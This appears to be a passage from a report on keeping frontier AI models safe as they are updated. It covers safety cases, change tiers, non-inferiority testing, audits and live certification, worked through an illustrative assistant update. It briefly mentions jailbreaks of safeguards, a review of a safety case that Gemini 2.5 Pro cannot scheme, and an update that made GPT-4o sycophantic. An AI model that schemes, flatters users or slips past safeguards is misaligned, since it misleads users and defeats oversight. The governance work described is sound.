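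The Pentagon held that control should belong to the user. MeriTalk quotes acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company". One way to provide this is to let the supplier build each new version and the customer decide whether and when to install it. The customer could then test the new version and keep the old one if the new one refused too many legitimate requests. But the tests might miss a rare refusal that the supplier had trained into the model, and a customer who never updated would have to accept the old version's flaws.

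A customer's veto is also harder to defend when a flaw endangers other people. If thousands of businesses could each decline a fix for a jailbreak that helps attackers write malware, attackers would only need to find one that had declined it. The provider therefore has a good case for tightening safeguards against severe misuse immediately, as long as it tells customers. The provider has no such reason to rush a change in the model's tone, and a business that relies on version 4.1 should have time to test version 4.2 before the provider withdraws 4.1.

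## A change procedure for a frontier model, step by step

The developer of the friendlier assistant could build a change procedure largely from practices that engineers, device makers and some AI companies already use. It would first need a written argument that version 4.1 is safe, so that people can work out which parts of the argument an update undermines.

### Safety cases that stay current

Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The scope describes the system and how people will use it, the objectives set the acceptable risk, and the arguments explain why the system meets those objectives. The evidence, such as test results, supports the arguments.

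Their sample case allows for a year's expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, and for further training that uses about 10% of the computation in the original training run. Once either allowance runs out, the case expires and the developer has to prepare a new one. This rule is useful against growing capability, but fine-tuning on 12,000 friendly conversations would use only a tiny fraction of the training allowance.

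*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could maintain a safety case between releases. Testers keep looking for ways past the safeguards, and the developer uses their results to forecast the risk one month ahead. If the forecast approaches the limit, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches it. The month is a placeholder for however long the developer needs to respond.

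In this example, the developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours to block new jailbreaks. The case therefore covers a system that changes daily, but only for one kind of misuse. The testers would probably not notice if the retraining also made the assistant more flattering.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a template for updates. Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim with a formal change procedure, a comparison with an earlier version, safety measurements that stay within preset limits, and a log of approvals. Each piece of evidence is dated and linked to a version.

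The comparison is the weak part, because it requires only that the update cause no statistically significant decline. A non-inferiority test against a fixed reference version would be better. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system for assessing tenders, but that example uses a different template, so it doesn't show how well this one works.

Published safety cases and policies are often vague about when they stop applying. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and scaffold, and recommended stating what behaviour would invalidate the argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier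 Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and recommends more detail on what would make an update necessary.

### What the developer sets up in advance

The developer computes an identifier for the whole deployed stack from the hashes or version numbers of its parts, including the system prompt, classifiers and routing rules. If any part changes, the identifier changes. The API returns it with every answer, and the developer records it in every safety evaluation.

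Each app, region or group of users with a different configuration gets its own identifier. Otherwise, an evaluation may describe safeguards that some conversations lack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one case of conversations running without a safeguard.

The developer then lists each safety claim, the evidence for it, and the parts of the stack it depends on. The names, dates and figures in the rest of this example are illustrative. The developer has replaced its test of 100 dangerous requests with one of 5,000 to detect small declines.

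| Claim about version 4.1 | Evidence | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses at least 97% of dangerous requests | 4,900 of 5,000 refused | Weights, system prompt |
| It recommends a dangerous dose in at most 1 in 1,000 answers about medicines | None in 3,000 answers | Weights, system prompt |
| It challenges at least 92% of users who describe a dangerous plan, such as stopping a medicine | 950 of 1,000 challenged | Weights, system prompt |
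| It can cause harm only through what it writes | It has no tools | Tools |
| A classifier blocks at least 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks | 1,930 of 2,000 blocked | The classifier, which reads only the user's message |

All evidence expires after six months, even if the stack hasn't changed. It expires sooner if someone finds a jailbreak that contradicts it or people start using the assistant very differently.

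The developer sorts each proposed change into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Typical changes | Tests before full release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Moving to identical servers, fixing a display bug | Automatic comparison of answers from the old and new stacks | Two engineers |
| Limited | Retraining a classifier, making a narrow edit to the system prompt | Every test for the claims that depend on that part | A safety team separate from the product team |
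| Major | New weights, a new tool, a new group of users | Tests for all affected claims, a search for new types of harm, and hands-on testing | A senior manager, after independent review |

If engineers can't rule out an effect that belongs in a higher tier, they use that tier, much as reactor operators do under 10 CFR 50.59. When several changes go out together, the whole release takes the highest tier of any change in it, and the developer tests the combination. In an emergency, the developer may tighten a safeguard immediately and test afterwards, but may not loosen one before testing the change.

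To limit accumulated changes, the developer compares every limited or major update with both the latest version and a reference version, the last one to pass a full assessment. The refusal rate, for example, may not fall more than one percentage point below that of either version. A full assessment every six months sets a new reference. Performance could still decline slowly from one reference to the next (bio-creep), so each version must also meet the fixed limits in the list of claims.

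### Version 4.2 from proposal to release

On day 1, the product team proposes the new weights, the new system prompt and the code-running tool, and attaches the provenance record. A safety engineer puts the weights and the tool in the major tier. The prompt alone might have been a limited change, but it is in the same release, so the whole update is major.

Because the weights and prompt are new, the developer has to re-examine the claims about refusals, doses and dangerous plans. The tool makes the fourth claim false, so the developer has to replace it with the claim that the code runs in isolation and cannot reach the internet or the user's other files. The evidence for the cyberattack classifier is still valid because the classifier hasn't changed and reads only the user's message. The developer will have to find out through monitoring whether people phrase their requests differently to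 a friendlier assistant.

Half of the test requests imitate the style of the friendly-chat dataset, and some come in the middle of a long, warm conversation. On day 8, the new weights fail because the model challenges the user's dangerous plan in only 880 of 1,000 cases (88%), below the 92% minimum. The developer adds training examples of warm answers that disagree with the user, and trains again. Retraining produces different weights, so the developer repeats all the tests with new questions.

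| Test on day 20 | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 | 95% confidence interval for the change | Limit on the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous requests | 4,905 of 5,000 | 4,890 of 5,000 | From a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.1 | 1 point |
| Challenges dangerous plans | 948 of 1,000 | 944 of 1,000 | From a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.1 | 3 points |
| Recommends a dangerous dose | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | Not calculated | Fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 |

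The intervals assume that the versions gave different outcomes for 105 of the dangerous requests and 60 of the dangerous plans. Version 4.2 passes all three tests.

The independent reviewers then find that code run by the tool can read files from a user's earlier conversations, so the new claim about isolation is false. The developer had tested the assistant both with and without the tool, and the table gives the results without it. On day 30, the senior manager therefore approves the weights and prompt but holds back the tool.

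The public record of the decision contains the following.

| Entry | Public record |
|---|---|
| Stack | 5f3a replaces c208, which remains available for rollback |
| Changes | New weights (hash beginning d3f8); system prompt 18 replaces 17 |
| Tier | Major |
| Claims reopened | Refusals, dangerous doses, dangerous plans |
| Evidence kept | Cyberattack classifier, until its existing expiry date |
| Failed attempts | Weights beginning 9b41 challenged only 88% of dangerous plans |
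| Held back | Code-running tool, because it was not properly isolated |
| Review | The reviewers' name, conclusions and disagreements |
| Expiry | Six months after the day 20 tests |

The refusal rate is now 0.3 points below version 4.1's, which leaves later updates only 0.7 points before they reach the limit.

The developer releases version 4.2 in stages and checks that every server reports the approved identifier. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Barrett and colleagues cite the case as evidence that a single mistake under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm.

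The record should be machine-readable and cover the chatbot as well as the API. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine developers published a machine-readable changelog. Of the seven developers that also ran a chatbot, only Mistral included chatbot updates in its changelog for developers.

### Auditing a model that keeps changing

An annual audit of the assistant could be out of date before the auditor published it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose checking each part of a company's work as often as that part tends to change. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information.

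| What changes | How often to audit it | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and safety culture | Once or twice a year | Check whether staff follow the procedure and can delay a release |
| Training, releases and incidents | After each important event | Review the claims that version 4.2 reopened |
| API behaviour and configuration | Continuously, by software | Compare the identifiers in use with the public record |

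The auditor can't examine every routine change but can check a random sample. If 5% of routine changes belonged in a higher tier, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Brundage and colleagues also propose live certification. A certificate would name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it covers, and define the changes that require a new review. If any of these conditions stopped holding, the certificate would be downgraded automatically until an auditor reviewed the change. For the assistant, the auditor could add stack 5f3a to the certificate after reviewing version 4.2, and suspend the certificate if monitoring found an identifier missing from the record.

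The value of such a certificate depends on what the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. An auditor today could therefore check the developer's records against its procedure, but could not be sure that the records were complete.

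### Cost and delay

A slow procedure delays fixes, tempts people to bypass it, and takes a lot of staff time. Barrett and colleagues needed six people, each working about a day a week for three months, for one round of review of one safety case, which they estimate at four person-months. At that rate, reviewing 26 major updates a year would occupy almost nine people full time, and a three-month review can't keep up with releases every two weeks.

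The developer can reduce the work of review by having reviewers study the full safety case once and then examine only the claims that an update reopens. Barrett and colleagues spent part of their time reconstructing information that closer contact with Google DeepMind might have provided. Anthropic suggests in its policy that one risk analysis could cover a broad category of models. A shared analysis would help when the documents are long, as with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which runs to 186 pages according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

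The developer could also combine several rounds of fine-tuning into one major release each quarter and retrain its classifiers in between. Major changes would still take weeks, and a competitor without such a procedure could release first. Anthropic similarly warns that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The procedure can't solve this problem unless competitors have to follow it too.

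### Secret prompts and classifiers

Publishing the text of a prompt or the details of a classifier could help attackers and competitors. Even a notice that a classifier has changed could tell attackers when to try again.

The public record needs only identifiers, test results and a general description of each change. The developer could also tell the auditor about a safeguard change at once but wait a fixed period, such as 30 days, before publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors examine sensitive material on company premises or on monitored devices. Companies planning a merger already use similar arrangements.

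Secure hardware might eventually let auditors test a model without the developer seeing the tests or the auditor copying the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in production. The public would still have to trust the auditor's account of anything kept secret. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a refusal of access against a company if it has no good reason for refusing.

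### Developers who grade their own changes

The developer writes the claims, chooses the tests, classifies the changes and may pay the reviewer. It could classify a major change as limited, or leave out a claim it expects to fail. Boeing's failure to identify MCAS as a significant change shows how much can depend on the first classification.

Anthropic still writes its own Risk Reports, but it has added some outside checks. In April 2026, it changed its policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. METR has also reviewed the company's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

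Under this procedure, auditors would sample the tier decisions, reviewers would add tests the developer hadn't seen, and the developer would publish failed attempts. These measures make it harder to hide a bad decision, but they don't remove the reviewers' incentive to please a company that might hire them again.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors' payment never depend on the result, that auditors disclose financial ties, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want auditors to avoid getting much of their income from one client, though this may be difficult with so few frontier developers. They call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors without relying on the audited company. A regulator or industry body that assigned reviewers would address the problem more directly, but a single developer can't create one by changing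 its own procedure.

### Whether there is much assurance to preserve

Configuration control at a reactor keeps a detailed safety analysis valid as the plant changes. If nobody has shown that version 4.1 of a model is safe, carefully proving that version 4.2 is no worse may add little except paperwork and false confidence.

The review of Google DeepMind's case supports this objection. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had done poorly on tests of stealth and situational awareness. They found only weak support for the more important claims that it lacked these abilities in deployment. They argue that behavioural tests of a black-box model can't by themselves provide enough assurance for such high-stakes decisions.

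Mathematical guarantees have the same limitation. The certified bounds of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work only if the original model already meets the chosen limit.

This objection is largely correct. The procedure can't turn weak evidence about version 4.1 into strong evidence about version 4.2, but it can stop a developer from losing a useful property without noticing, which happened to OpenAI when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It also makes gaps easier to see. For example, the list for version 4.1 contains only five claims, and none covers users who become emotionally dependent on the assistant. A certificate for version 4.2 should therefore list the claims that reviewers checked, not call the assistant safe in general.

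### Which parts could start now

The table shows which parts someone already uses, which are technically ready but not publicly known to be in use at any frontier developer, and which need more research.

| Part of the procedure | Status | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier for a deployment | In use | Replicate labels deployments with content hashes |
| Full evaluation when engineers can't rule out an adverse effect | In use | US reactor operators follow this rule |
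| Comparison with both the original and latest versions | In use | The FDA expects it in change control plans |
| Outside review of a developer's risk argument | In use | METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports |
| One identifier for the whole stack, in both evaluations and API answers | Ready | None of nine developers lets outsiders make this link |
| Public record with failed tests and expiry dates | Ready | It needs mainly record-keeping and a willingness to publish |
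| Certificate that lapses when an unlisted identifier appears | Ready in this simple form | Aviation and information security have related rules |
| Proof that production servers run the stated stack | Needs research | Trials of secure hardware have used small systems |
| Reliable prediction of which claims new weights will affect | Needs research | Developers have to test widely instead |
| Agreed definition of a material change | Needs research | Proposed thresholds are still illustrative |
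| Audits that can rule out deception | Needs research | The highest assurance levels are not yet feasible |

The developer could start with the stack identifier and the list of claims, which need no new science or outside permission. Independent testers could then use their existing detection methods to look for unrecorded changes.
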